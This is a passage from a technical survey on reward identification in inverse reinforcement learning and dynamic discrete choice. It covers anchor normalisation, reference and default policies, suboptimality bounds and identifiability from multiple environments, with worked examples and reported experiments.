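The policy π of a soft-optimal demonstrator at temperature 1 determines her reward only up to one number per state, c, because every reward of the form r = log π + c − γPc explains π. Economists usually fix c by assuming the reward of one action, called the anchor action, in every state, and they normally set it to zero. They tend to choose an action such as doing nothing, because they have some idea of its reward.

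The method relies on a result by Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller, who showed in 1993 that choice probabilities reveal differences in value. If a₀ is the anchor, then log π(a|s) − log π(a₀|s) equals Q(s,a) − Q(s,a₀) in the soft-optimal model, so an analyst who knows the anchor's value also knows the value of every other action. Kang shows how to find it. The anchor earns nothing now, so all its value comes from the next state, and Q(s,a₀) = γE[V(s′)]. The soft-optimal formula also gives Q(s,a₀) = V(s) + log π(a₀|s). Together, these equations give

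V(s) = −log π(a₀|s) + γ E[V(s′) | s, a₀]

This equation has only one solution. If the demonstrator rarely takes the anchor action in some state, that state gets a high value, because she evidently prefers other actions there. The reward is then r = log π + V − γPV.

The classic example is John Rust's 1987 study of when a manager replaces bus engines. Kang describes replacement as the anchor, with a payoff that the analyst specifies in advance. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, give a slightly different account, in which Rust assumed that replacing an engine costs the same unknown amount at every mileage and that an engine with no mileage costs nothing to run. With X levels of mileage, X numbers are undetermined. The equal replacement costs give X − 1 equations, and the zero running cost gives the last.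 Kalouptsidi and colleagues point out that any restrictions that determine the reward are equivalent to explicitly specifying the reward of one action.

### Fixing an average

An anchor isn't always available. The actions may be continuous, or the demonstrator may almost never take the one action whose payoff is known. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* and van der Laan and colleagues therefore use a more general condition, which fixes the average reward under a reference policy μ:

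Σ μ(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s) for every state s

The analyst chooses both μ and g. When g is zero, a μ that always takes the same action gives the anchor condition, and a uniform μ makes the rewards in each state sum to zero. The anchor may also differ from state to state.

To find the reward that meets the condition, we average r = log π + c − γPc over the actions that μ takes. Writing W for −c, the result is

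W(s) = Σ μ(a|s) [log π(a|s) − g(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) W(s′)]

This is the equation for the value of following μ when the reward is log π − g. It has exactly one solution, so c is no longer free. If Q^μ(s,a) = log π(a|s) − g(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) W(s′) is the value of taking a once and following μ afterwards, the normalised reward is

r(s,a) = Q^μ(s,a) − W(s) + g(s)

The analyst thus treats log π − g as a reward, works out each action's advantage over following μ, and adds g(s) to it.

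For a one-step decision with π = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), there is no future, and the formula only shifts log π by a constant:

| Normalisation | a1 | a2 | a3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a3 earns 0 | 1.95 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Average under uniform μ is 0 | 1.07 | −0.19 | −0.88 |
| Average under μ = π is 0 | 0.45 | −0.81 | −1.50 |

The differences between the actions are the same in every row.

With several states, different normalisations still give the same differences in total value between actions, but they can divide that value differently between immediate and future rewards. In the earlier example with two destinations, action a leads to s1, action b leads to s2, and the agent then stays where it is. The demonstrator's choices show that a is worth 1 more than b in total. If the analyst sets the rewards for b and for staying in either state to zero, the immediate reward for a is 1. If she instead sets the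 reward for staying in s1 to 0.5 and leaves the other two at zero, the immediate reward for a is −3.5.

### Estimating the normalised reward

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* turns the formula into a procedure called GenPQR (generalised policy-to-Q-to-reward), which has two steps:

1. Train a classifier to predict the demonstrator's action from the state. The logarithm of its predicted probabilities is an estimate û of log π.
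2. Estimate Q^μ by repeated regression. Start with Q̂ = 0, and for each recorded move from s to s′ by action a, compute the target û(s,a) − g(s) + γ Σ μ(a′|s′) Q̂(s′,a′). Fit a new Q̂ to these targets and repeat.

The reward estimate is Q̂ minus its average under μ, plus g. Unlike many IRL methods, this one never searches for an optimal policy. Changing the normalisation only requires redoing the second step.

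The choice of μ affects the accuracy of the estimate. The error bound for GenPQR contains the factor √C, where C is the largest ratio μ(a|s)/π(a|s). For π = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), C is 10 if the anchor is a3, 3.3 if μ is uniform, and 1 if μ = π. An action that the demonstrator rarely takes is therefore a statistically poor anchor, even if its payoff is certain. Errors also grow when π is nearly deterministic, because a small error in a tiny probability causes a large error in its logarithm.

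An earlier method, DeepPQR, which Sinong Geng and colleagues published in 2020, handles only anchor actions. It estimates the anchor's value from the moves in which the demonstrator took the anchor, while GenPQR's regression uses all moves. The GenPQR experiments compared the two in a simulated environment with five actions, using the same estimate of π for both and repeating each test 100 times:

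| Demonstrations | Share of anchor actions | DeepPQR's mean squared error | GenPQR's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16% | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

GenPQR's advantage over DeepPQR nearly disappears when the anchor action is common and the data are plentiful, and it grows with the number of actions. With 2,500 demonstrations and 40 actions, the anchor action appears only about 800 times, and DeepPQR's error rises above 4 while GenPQR's stays below 0.5.

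The anchor's true reward was zero in these simulations, so the experiments test how well each method estimates the normalised reward, but not what happens when the normalisation is false. The error measure also depends on the zero point. With 1,000 demonstrations, using log π directly as the reward gave an error of 3.40, the worst in the main comparison, while the best version of GenPQR gave 0.37. Yet exact knowledge of log π is enough to compare any two policies correctly in the demonstrator's own environment.

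The last experiment estimated g(s) from data instead of setting it by convention. One sample recorded the states and actions of a demonstrator with 20 possible actions. A second sample recorded states and noisy measurements of the reward, but no actions. The average measured reward in each state estimates g(s) for μ = π, so the two samples together determine the reward, which neither can do alone. With 5,000 trajectories in the second sample, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 for GenPQR with the correct zero anchor. With 100 trajectories, the two methods were about equally accurate.

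### Harmless for some questions

Kang calls the anchor "a normalization, not a restriction", because it doesn't limit which policies the model can explain. Gao (2026) writes in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* that the same device is "famously *not* free" in dynamic choice models. Both are right, because whether the anchor is harmless depends on how the analyst uses the reward.

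Under Gao's test, which is close to the ambiguity tolerance of Skalse and colleagues, a normalisation is harmless if every reward in the class gives the same answer. Otherwise, the precise answer comes from the normalisation, not from the model or the data. Gao gives the example of a day that warms from 1°C to 11°C. The temperature rises by 1,000% in Celsius, 53% in Fahrenheit and 3.6% in Kelvin. "Ten degrees Celsius warmer" describes the weather, but the percentages depend on where each scale puts its zero. Percentage changes in a person's welfare have the same defect when the zero point of her utility is arbitrary.

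More demonstrations don't help an analyst check the zero point. As *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) notes, data can't refute the assumption that the reference action has zero utility unless the analyst adds further restrictions. In the example with two destinations, an analyst who sets the rewards of b and both staying actions to zero predicts that the demonstrator will still prefer a after the destinations swap. He is wrong if her reward came from being in s1, but he can't tell that from her original choices.

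Kalouptsidi and colleagues work out which predictions about behaviour don't depend on the normalisation. For any action a and reference action J, the choices determine the difference

(I − γP_a)⁻¹ r_a − (I − γP_J)⁻¹ r_J

where r_a lists the rewards for a in every state and P_a the transition probabilities under a. Each term is the value of taking the same action forever. The demonstrations reveal the difference between these values but neither value alone, so a prediction is safe if the difference is all it needs.

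The analyst can predict the response to a fixed subsidy, because adding a known amount to some rewards changes the difference by a known amount. She can also predict what happens if an action is removed, provided that the transitions for the remaining actions stay the same. She generally can't predict the response to a percentage subsidy on one action, because it multiplies the two terms by different factors and she would need to know each term separately. She generally can't predict the response to a change in the transition probabilities either, because it alters the matrices inside the terms.

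An example by Kalouptsidi and colleagues shows how this affects policy advice. A firm pays an entry cost to join a market, earns profits minus a fixed cost in each later period that it stays, and receives a scrap value when it leaves. Its choices don't determine all three amounts, so researchers usually set one of them to zero. To put numbers on the example, let γ = 0.9 and suppose that the true fixed cost is 1, the entry cost 9 and the scrap value 4. Raising the scrap value by x has no effect on behaviour if the entry cost rises by 0.9x and the fixed cost falls by 0.1x. The two normalisations then give:

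| | True amounts | Fixed cost set to 0 | Scrap value set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | 1 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Entry cost | 9 | 18 | 5.4 |
| Scrap value | 4 | 14 | 0 |
| Entering and leaving one period later | −5.4 | −5.4 | −5.4 |
| The same, with a fixed subsidy of 4.5 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| The same, with half the entry cost paid | −0.9 | 3.6 | −2.7 |

All three columns fit the firm's behaviour and give the same prediction for the fixed subsidy. If the government instead pays half the entry cost, the analyst who set the fixed cost to zero predicts that firms can profit by repeatedly entering and leaving. The analyst who set the scrap value to zero underestimates how attractive entry is. Her estimate of the entry cost can be negative if the true scrap value is high enough, and halving a negative cost would discourage entry.

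The problem also appears with real data. Paul Scott's earlier model of American farmland set some of the costs of switching between uses to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues added resale prices of land, which reflect its future value to the owner, and rejected the assumption that those costs were zero. The model predicted the same long-run response of land use to crop returns with or without that assumption. But the two versions predicted opposite effects from a higher cost of replanting crops, which is similar to a fertiliser tax.

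Even a fixed subsidy isn't always safe when several agents respond to each other. The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) explains that a change in one firm's payoffs changes its choices, which affect its rivals much as transition probabilities do.

A normalisation can also become a real restriction if the analyst combines it with other assumptions. For example, if she assumes that rewards depend only on the state and sets the anchor's reward to zero everywhere, all rewards must be zero, and the model can no longer explain most behaviour.

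### Explaining only the departures from a default

A boat without an engine drifts downstream. An observer who expects boats to move in every direction equally often would conclude that the crew likes going downstream. If he knew about the current, he would infer the crew's aims from where the boat's movement differs from drifting.

To model this, suppose the demonstrator maximises her expected reward minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ π(a|s) log [π(a|s)/μ(a|s)], in each state she visits. This quantity is zero when she follows the default policy μ and grows as she departs from it. Her policy is then

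π(a|s) = μ(a|s) exp((Q(s,a) − V(s)) / λ)

so she takes an action more often than the default only if its value exceeds V(s). Rearranging gives Q − V = λ log(π/μ), and since Q = r + γPV, the rewards that explain her behaviour are

r = λ log(π/μ) + c − γPc

for any function c of the state. If μ is uniform over the same number of actions everywhere, this is the familiar class for a soft-optimal demonstrator, apart from a constant. Any other default replaces log π with a log ratio. The same ratio reappears when researchers fine-tune a language model, with the base model as μ.

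For the one-step demonstrator with π = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), λ = 1 and c = 0, three possible defaults give these rewards:

| Default μ | a1 | a2 | a3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.74 | −0.51 | −1.20 |
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | −0.25 | 1.39 | 0.69 |

With the last default, the action she takes most often has the lowest reward, because she takes it less often than she would by default. A normalisation can't change the order of the rewards, since it adds the same number to all three. A wrong default can reverse comparisons between policies in the original environment, which a wrong zero point leaves unchanged.

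The analyst can't tell from the demonstrations which default is right, because an agent with default μ and reward r behaves exactly like one with a uniform default and reward r + λ log μ. She therefore needs other evidence about μ, such as the physics of the system or the demonstrator's behaviour when nothing is at stake. Choosing a default doesn't determine c either, so she still has to normalise to get a single reward. She can use the formula for the normalised reward with λ log(π/μ) in place of log π, and with a different reference policy for the average.

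A default also acts as a baseline, whether or not the analyst intends it. If c = 0, the demonstrator's average reward in each state is λ times a KL divergence, which is never negative, while the average under μ is never positive. Shaping doesn't change the comparison from a given starting state, so the inferred reward always ranks the demonstrator at least as high as the default, even if she departs from it by mistake.

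### From passive dynamics to diffusion policies

Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, take the default from the system itself. Its passive dynamics p(x′|x) describe how the state x changes when nobody controls it. A controller can impose any other transition probabilities π(x′|x) that don't require impossible moves, at a cost of

q(x) + KL divergence of π(·|x) from p(·|x)

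per step, where q(x) is the unknown cost of being in state x. If v(x) is the lowest expected total cost from x, the best policy makes π(x′|x) proportional to p(x′|x) exp(−v(x′)). The observed transitions therefore reveal v, and an explicit formula turns v into q.

Dvijotham and Todorov emphasise that the policy determines the cost function uniquely in this framework. This uniqueness depends on the form of the cost as well as on the default behaviour. The cost q depends only on the current state, which rules out shaping, since shaping would normally add a term that depends on the next state.

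They also show that the maximum-entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues is a special case of theirs in which the passive dynamics are uniform. They consider that restriction particularly unsuitable for physical systems, whose natural motion a good controller exploits. But they compared their method with earlier IRL methods on a grid with uniform passive dynamics. Their method recovered a value function close to the true one, and the maximum-entropy method gave the same result but took about 20 times as long. The comparison therefore supports the algorithm but doesn't test whether an informative default helps.

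In *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Boularias, Kober and Peters, 2011), the default is a distribution over whole trajectories. Boularias and colleagues let Q(τ) be the probability of trajectory τ under a baseline policy (which needn't be worse than the demonstrator) and look for the distribution P that minimises

Σ P(τ) log [P(τ)/Q(τ)]

while keeping each average feature within a small tolerance of its demonstrated value. The solution is

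P(τ) = Q(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z

where f(τ) holds the trajectory's feature totals and θ the reward weights. In an environment without chance events, the total reward θ·f(τ) is thus the log ratio of P to Q, plus a constant. When chance plays a part, the formula also makes lucky outcomes more probable, the same flaw that makes the 2008 maximum-entropy method overstate an agent's taste for risk.

The main practical benefit is that the analyst doesn't need to know the transition probabilities. To adjust θ, she has to compare the demonstrated features with those that P predicts. She can estimate the prediction from trajectories that she collects with any policy that covers the relevant actions, giving each trajectory the weight

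exp(θ·f(τ)) × (probability of its actions under the baseline) / (probability of its actions under the sampling policy)

The transition probabilities appear in both P and the sampling distribution, so they cancel.

Boularias and colleagues tested this on a 50-by-50 grid with random penalties and one goal, using ten demonstrations. Maximum entropy with an estimated transition model failed to learn that the goal was valuable, and its policy earned about zero per step. The relative-entropy method found a reward similar to the true one after sampling only ten additional trajectories. On a simulated racetrack, where the transitions were easy to estimate, both methods did nearly as well as the expert. The relative-entropy method's advantage on the grid therefore seems to come from avoiding a poor transition model. Neither experiment varied the baseline to measure its effect.

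*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the log ratio for continuous actions. It starts with a diffusion policy, a model that turns random noise into an action through many small corrections. These corrections give the gradient of log π with respect to the action, which points toward actions the expert is more likely to take. Subtracting the gradient of log μ gives the gradient of Q/λ, from which a neural network learns Q. This gradient can't determine a term that depends only on the state, so the method estimates that term in a separate stage before extracting the reward. On robot-control and maze tasks, it was usually two to three times faster than the fastest alternative, with rewards of similar or better quality.

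They suggest a uniform or Gaussian distribution for μ because its gradient is easy to compute, but the choice affects the inferred reward. Compared with a uniform default, a Gaussian centred on zero with variance σ² adds λa²/(2σ²) to the inferred reward for an action of size a. If the actions are a robot's movements, an analyst who chooses this Gaussian assumes that the robot would normally make small ones, so she will infer a stronger preference behind every large one.

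## What happens when the reference policy is badly chosen?

The return-gap rule picks the feasible reward under which the demonstrators outperform a baseline by the most. It can pick the wrong reward even if the baseline really does worse than the demonstrators.

Suppose there is one state with three actions and the true reward is (1, 0, 0). The demonstrator takes a1 in 60% of cases and a2 in 40%. Her true suboptimality gap is 0.4, and she declares a bound of exactly 0.4, so the constraints don't exclude the true reward. With a uniform baseline, the return gap of a candidate reward is

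(0.6 − 1/3)r1 + (0.4 − 1/3)r2 + (0 − 1/3)r3 ≈ 0.27r1 + 0.07r2 − 0.33r3

This is largest when a1 has all the reward, so the rule picks (1, 0, 0), which is correct.

Now suppose the baseline instead takes a1 half the time and a3 half the time. It earns 0.5 under the true reward, compared with the demonstrator's 0.6, so it is still worse. But the return gap becomes

0.1r1 + 0.4r2 − 0.5r3

and the rule now favours a2. Only the declared bound stops it from giving a2 all the reward. If a2 is the best action, the demonstrator's gap is 0.6(r2 − r1), and keeping this below 0.4 means that r2 can exceed r1 by at most 2/3. The rule therefore picks (1/6, 5/6, 0), which has a return gap of 0.35, while the true reward has only 0.1. A planner that optimises the chosen reward always takes a2 and earns nothing, which is worse than both the demonstrator and the baseline.

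For example, a1 could be careful driving, a2 speeding and a3 stalling the engine. Experienced drivers mostly drive carefully but sometimes speed. Learners drive carefully half the time and stall the rest. Experienced drivers differ from learners mainly by speeding and not stalling, so the rule gives most of the reward to speeding.

The rule multiplies each action's reward by how much more often the demonstrator takes that action than the baseline does. It therefore favours the actions demonstrators take more often than the baseline, rather than the ones they take most often. With one state and a uniform baseline, the action with the largest difference is also the one demonstrators take most often, because the baseline subtracts the same amount from every action.

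### How much worse the baseline has to be

Kim and colleagues require a baseline that is "substantially worse" than the demonstrators. The example shows why the word "substantially" matters, but also that the size of the difference isn't all that counts:

| Baseline's shares of a1, a2 and a3 | Baseline's true earnings | Reward picked |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.33 | (1, 0, 0) |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | (1, 0, 0) |
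| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 | (1/6, 5/6, 0) |
| 0.1, 0, 0.9 | 0.1 | (1, 0, 0) |

When there is one state and only one action has any value, the rule is certain to pick the true reward if the return gap between the demonstrator and the baseline is larger than the demonstrator's suboptimality gap, which is how far her return falls below the best policy's. The return gap under any candidate reward is a weighted average of how much more often the demonstrator takes each action than the baseline does, so it can't exceed the largest of these differences. For the valuable action, the difference equals the true return gap. For any other action, it is at most the share of cases in which the demonstrator takes that action. That share can't exceed her total share of mistakes, which equals her suboptimality gap. So if the true return gap is larger than her suboptimality gap, the valuable action has the largest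 difference and the rule picks the true reward.

In the example, the baseline would have to trail by more than 0.4 to meet this condition. The baseline that splits its time between a1 and a2 trails by only 0.1, but the rule picks the right reward because this baseline makes the demonstrator's mistake more often than she does. A weak baseline is most dangerous when its mistakes differ from hers.

An analyst can't check the condition directly, because both gaps depend on the true reward. But she can run the rule with several plausible baselines. If they lead to different rewards, the result depends on her choice of baseline, though they may all be wrong even if they agree.

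### Habit or preference

A reference policy that describes default behaviour can also mislead, and demonstrations can't reveal the error. Suppose someone takes the train on 80% of days and the bus on 20%, and the penalty weight λ for departing from her default is 1. If her default is to take each equally often, the train must be worth log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, more to her than the bus. If her default is already to take the train 80% of the time, the two are worth the same to her and she takes the train more often out of habit. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* models habits as a default policy that biases an agent towards the actions it usually takes.

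No record of her journeys can distinguish these explanations. In each state s, an agent with default μ receives on average

Σ π(a|s) [r(s,a) − λ log(π(a|s)/μ(a|s))] = Σ π(a|s) [r(s,a) + λ log μ(a|s) − λ log π(a|s)]

The reward and the default appear only in the sum r + λ log μ. The same sum appears in the value formula that Uchibe and Doya (2020), in *Forward and inverse reinforcement learning sharing network weights and hyperparameters*, use for imitation learning. Now replace μ with any other default μ′ that allows the same actions, and replace the reward with

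r′ = r + λ log(μ/μ′)

Then r′ + λ log μ′ = r + λ log μ, so every policy earns the same total as before. The best policy is therefore unchanged, so the two agents produce any given record with the same probability.

The proof doesn't use the transition probabilities or the discount factor, so observing the agent in other environments doesn't help either if her reward, default and λ stay the same. This makes the problem harder than potential shaping, which a second environment can sometimes resolve.

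In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove more generally that if an agent may be irrational in unknown ways, an observer can't uniquely separate her behaviour into a reward and a method of planning. They also show that preferring simple explanations isn't enough to rule out badly wrong ones. If the default is unknown, for instance, the simplest reward is zero everywhere, and it fits perfectly if the default equals the observed policy. The simplest default is uniform, but it treats every habit as a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions that can't be inferred from behaviour alone.

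A badly chosen reference policy is harmless if the analyst keeps using it alongside the inferred reward. Suppose a traveller's train journeys can be explained by either preference or habit, and a subsidy then makes the bus worth 1 more to her. Both explanations predict that she will take the train about 60% of the time. But an assistant that books her journeys and maximises only the inferred reward will always choose the train if the analyst assumed preference, and always the bus if he assumed habit.

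*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) examines whether a slightly wrong behavioural model causes a proportionally small error in the reward. For a default policy, the error is λ log(μ/μ′), so it depends on the ratio of the probabilities. Assuming a default probability of 0.51 when the true one is 0.50 changes the inferred reward by only 0.02λ. Assuming 0.01 when the true one is 0.001 changes it by 2.3λ, although the difference in probability is about the same.

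### What a worm does by default

Biologists face this problem when they infer what an animal wants from how it moves. Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018) studied the worm *C. elegans* on plates that were warmer at one end in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*. They described each worm's state by the temperature it felt and how fast that temperature was changing. Before inferring any reward, they modelled the worm's passive movement, P, as continuing in roughly the same direction with random fluctuations. As in Dvijotham and Todorov's framework, the worm departs from P to reach states of higher value. Worms raised with food at 20°C seemed to value reaching that temperature and staying there, as well as moving along lines of constant temperature.

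The choice of reference policy P matters because a worm that can't turn sharply may keep moving toward warmth without preferring it. If P didn't account for the worm's momentum, some of this movement would look like a preference for warmth.

Yamaguchi and colleagues' model assumes that the reward depends only on the state, so the data can rule out some choices of P. Two choices P and P′ can fit the same behaviour exactly only if log(P/P′) is a function of the next state plus a function of the current one. The data still can't rule out some important alternatives. For example, a passive drift towards 20°C could produce the same movements as a preference for 20°C.

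Yamaguchi and colleagues checked their model by simulating worms with the inferred values, and these worms gathered near 20°C. They would have done so even if the cause were drift. The comparison with starved worms is more informative, because those worms moved away from the temperature at which they had grown up. If hunger doesn't change how worms move passively, a fixed drift can't explain both results.

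### Two references for simulated robots

Chen and colleagues tested how much the reference policy matters for their diffusion-based method. They used three robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo and inferred rewards from the same demonstrations with two different references. One was uniform over the allowed actions. The other was a Gaussian whose mean and spread depended on the state. A neural network set these values, and Chen and colleagues froze it beforehand without fitting it to the demonstrations. The table shows the average return per episode, with standard deviations:

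| Robot | Uniform reference | Gaussian reference | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 285 ± 28 | 208 ± 7 | 316 ± 1 |
| Walker2d | 4,933 ± 53 | 4,722 ± 230 | 5,861 ± 74 |
| Hopper | 3,414 ± 210 | 3,868 ± 80 | 4,098 ± 248 |

Switching from the uniform reference to the Gaussian lowered the return from 90% to 66% of the expert's on Swimmer, but raised it from 83% to 94% on Hopper. On Walker2d the return fell from 84% to 81%, a difference of about one standard deviation of the Gaussian runs.

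The Hopper result is surprising because the uniform reference should be the correct one. The experts were trained with soft actor-critic, which maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, and this is equivalent to having a uniform default. The Gaussian's advantage on Hopper therefore probably doesn't come from describing the expert's default behaviour better.

One possible explanation is that the reference affects both which reward explains the demonstrations and which sampled actions the method uses to estimate the value of each state. A Gaussian may supply more useful samples for some robots even if it is the wrong default. Separating these effects would require changing the reference in the formula while keeping the sampled actions the same.

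### Bounds that are too tight or too loose

A badly declared suboptimality bound can also cause the return-gap rule to fail. In the example at the start of this section, the demonstrator's true gap was 0.4. If she declares something else, the rule picks these rewards:

| Declared bound | With the uniform baseline | With the baseline split between a1 and a3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 or more | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
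| 0.4 (correct) | (1, 0, 0) | (1/6, 5/6, 0) |
| 0.2 | (3/4, 1/4, 0) | (1/3, 2/3, 0) |
| 0 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | (1/2, 1/2, 0) |

A bound below 0.4 excludes the true reward, because the demonstrator's mistakes lose more reward than the bound allows. With a bound of zero, a2 must be as good as a1, since she takes both. When the baseline is badly chosen, no bound makes the rule prefer a1.

Solving the linear program doesn't reveal when a bound is too tight. With bounds alone, a solution always exists, because every demonstrator is optimal under a constant reward. Adding comparisons between demonstrators can reveal some errors. If Ann is known to outperform Ben by at least 0.3, Ben's gap must be at least 0.3. If Ben declares a bound of 0.1, no reward satisfies both conditions, so the program has no solution.

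Even a tiny error can exclude the true reward. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) gives a proof using a one-step problem with many equally likely states, in which action a1 always earns the same unknown amount between −1 and 1 and action a2 earns nothing. Suppose that a1 truly earns 1, and that the demonstrator takes it in 999 of 1,000 states and takes a2 in the other. Her average reward is then 0.001 below the best possible. If she declares a bound of zero on this gap, the only feasible value for a1 is 0, a degenerate reward under which both actions earn the same. If she declares a bound of 0.001, the true value is feasible again.

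Lazzati and colleagues propose measuring how well each reward fits rather than accepting or rejecting it. In their example, an expert eats a muffin when cake and soup are also available. One candidate reward assigns 0.99 to the muffin and 1 to the cake, while another assigns 0 to the muffin and 1 to the cake. The expert's choice falls short of the best option by 0.01 under the first reward and by 1 under the second. A bound of zero on this gap rejects both rewards, even though the first is nearly right. Measuring the gap shows this difference, but it doesn't settle which reward to choose, since a constant reward still fits perfectly.

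A bound that is too loose excludes few rewards or none. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* notes that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 1/(1 − γ) in total, so at γ = 0.9 a bound of 10 or more has no effect. In one example, an optimal agent takes one action and a weaker expert takes another, and a bound of ξ lets the rewards for these actions differ by at most ξ. If all pairs of rewards between 0 and 1 are equally likely, a bound of 0.5 removes 25% of the pairs that fit the optimal agent, and a bound of 0.1 removes 81%.

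Kim and colleagues require all rewards to sum to 1, which changes the scale. No policy's gap can then exceed the largest single reward, so a bound of 0.1 on the gap can't exclude any reward function that gives at most 0.1 to each state-action pair. In a large environment, a huge variety of functions meet this condition, including some under which the demonstrators earn nothing.

Lazzati and colleagues also consider a lower limit on the demonstrator's gap, which an analyst can use to exclude constant rewards if the demonstrator is known to make serious mistakes. But the feasible rewards may then form separate regions, which a single linear program can't describe. A lower limit also wouldn't correct the choice in the driving example, because the demonstrator's gap is 0.4 under both (1, 0, 0) and (1/6, 5/6, 0).

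Kim and colleagues suggest tightening unknown bounds gradually while checking held-out data, but this doesn't always lead to the right bounds. In the three-action example with a uniform baseline, the chosen reward stays at (1, 0, 0) until the bound falls below 0.4, which is the demonstrator's true gap. With the badly chosen baseline, the reward starts to change at 0.6, which is her gap under the wrong reward (0, 1, 0).

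Validating the inferred reward on more demonstrations from the same people wouldn't reveal the error either, because those people would make the same mistakes. The analyst needs a separate measure of success, such as whether an agent trained on the inferred reward completes the task.

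## Can more data or stronger assumptions remove the ambiguity instead?

More demonstrations of the same kind can't distinguish between rewards that all predict the same behaviour. But an observer may be able to rule out most of the candidates by watching the demonstrator in different circumstances, or by making a justified assumption about the form of her reward. In the best case, only one reward remains, up to a constant that doesn't affect her choices.

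### A commuter during a train strike

The commuter from the first section can stay or go, both at home and at the office. Her reward is 1 for staying at the office and 0 for everything else. Suppose she is soft-optimal with temperature 1 and discount factor 0.9. Then she goes to the office 66.5% of the time when she is at home, and stays 84.4% of the time when she is at the office.

An observer who knows all this except the reward can use the formula r = log π + c − γPc, where c has one unknown number for each state. Raising both numbers equally only adds a constant to all rewards, so the real unknown is the difference D = c(office) − c(home). The formula gives

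r(home, go) − r(home, stay) = 0.686 − 0.9D

r(office, stay) − r(office, go) = 1.686 − 0.9D

r(office, stay) − r(home, stay) = 0.924 + 0.1D

Every value of D fits her behaviour, and each implies a different reward.

Now the trains go on strike, so choosing "go" leaves her where she is. Both actions lead to the same future, so her choices depend only on the immediate rewards. At home she picks "go" and "stay" equally often, so they must have the same reward. At the office she stays 73.1% of the time, so the reward for staying is log(0.731/0.269) = 1 higher than the reward for trying to leave.

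The first equation must therefore equal 0, so D = 0.686/0.9 = 0.762. The third equation then gives 0.924 + 0.076 = 1. The observer now knows every difference between the four rewards, and only an additive constant remains unknown.

The second equation gives 1.686 − 0.686 = 1, which matches her behaviour at the office during the strike. If she had stayed only 60% of the time, no reward would have fitted both sets of observations, and the observer would have learned that one of his assumptions was wrong. He could not check this with a single environment, because any policy that gives every action a positive probability has some reward that explains it.

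The calculation assumes that trying to leave carries the same reward whether or not the train runs. If the commuter enjoys the ride itself, the strike changes her reward as well as her environment.

### How different the environments must be

Cao and colleagues proved the general result. Take two environments with transition probabilities P and P̃ and discount factors γ and γ̃, and look for functions w and w̃ of the state with

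w(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ P̃(s′|s,a) w̃(s′) for every s and a

Each side is a shaping term, so a solution describes a change to the reward that doesn't alter the demonstrator's behavior in either environment. Cao and colleagues call the environments value-distinguishing if, in every solution, at least one of the two functions is constant. If we then assume that two soft-optimal demonstrators, one in each environment, have the same reward, their behavior determines that reward up to a constant, unless no single reward fits both. The two demonstrators can be the same person at different times.

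A second discount factor can be enough. With a discount factor of 0.5, the commuter would go to the office 58.6% of the time and stay there 79.4% of the time, and solving both sets of equations together again gives D = 0.762 for the original discount factor. But the solution divides by the difference between the two discount factors, which magnifies errors in the measured log probabilities about 2.5 times with 0.9 and 0.5, and about 100 times with 0.9 and 0.89. Cao and colleagues warn that the equations can be unstable like this in general, so environments may be too similar in practice even if they differ enough in theory to remove the ambiguity.

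*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* turns the condition into a test that a computer can run. With n states and two environments, there are 2n unknown values. The equations linking these values form a matrix, and the reward is unique up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank 2n − 1. In 100 random tests with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always the required 35. On a grid with 100 cells, lowering the share of random moves from 40% to 20% between the two environments was enough to meet the condition.

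The earlier example in which two destinations swap has three states, so it needs a rank of 5 to pass the test, but its rank is only 4. The swap does show whether the agent values taking action a or being in s1, because afterwards she still chooses a 73% of the time in the first case but only 27% in the second. But she never returns to the starting state s0, so adding 5 to both rewards there changes none of her choices before or after the swap. The level of those two rewards relative to the others therefore remains unknown.

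Some ambiguity remains no matter how many demonstrators there are. If the commuter's reward includes a bonus for sunny days, her actions don't affect that bonus in any city or at any discount factor, because she can't change the weather. The multiple-experts paper proves that the reward is never identifiable when the state includes such an exogenous variable. This is a serious limitation in economics, where prices and productivity often change independently of the agent. In the paper's model of a firm's investments, the identifiability test required a rank of 799, but the actual rank was 552.

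The paper offers two ways to handle this ambiguity. One is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. With three features, for output, remaining capital and investment, the firm's reward became identifiable, including the constant. The other is to aim only to predict behaviour in a particular new environment. If watching a demonstrator there would rule out no further candidate rewards, all the remaining candidates already lead to the right policy there. A second rank test checks whether this condition holds. On a windy grid with 400 states, demonstrations from four demonstrators who had faced different winds were enough to plan for any other distribution of winds, even though the reward remained ambiguous.

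### Choosing the experiments

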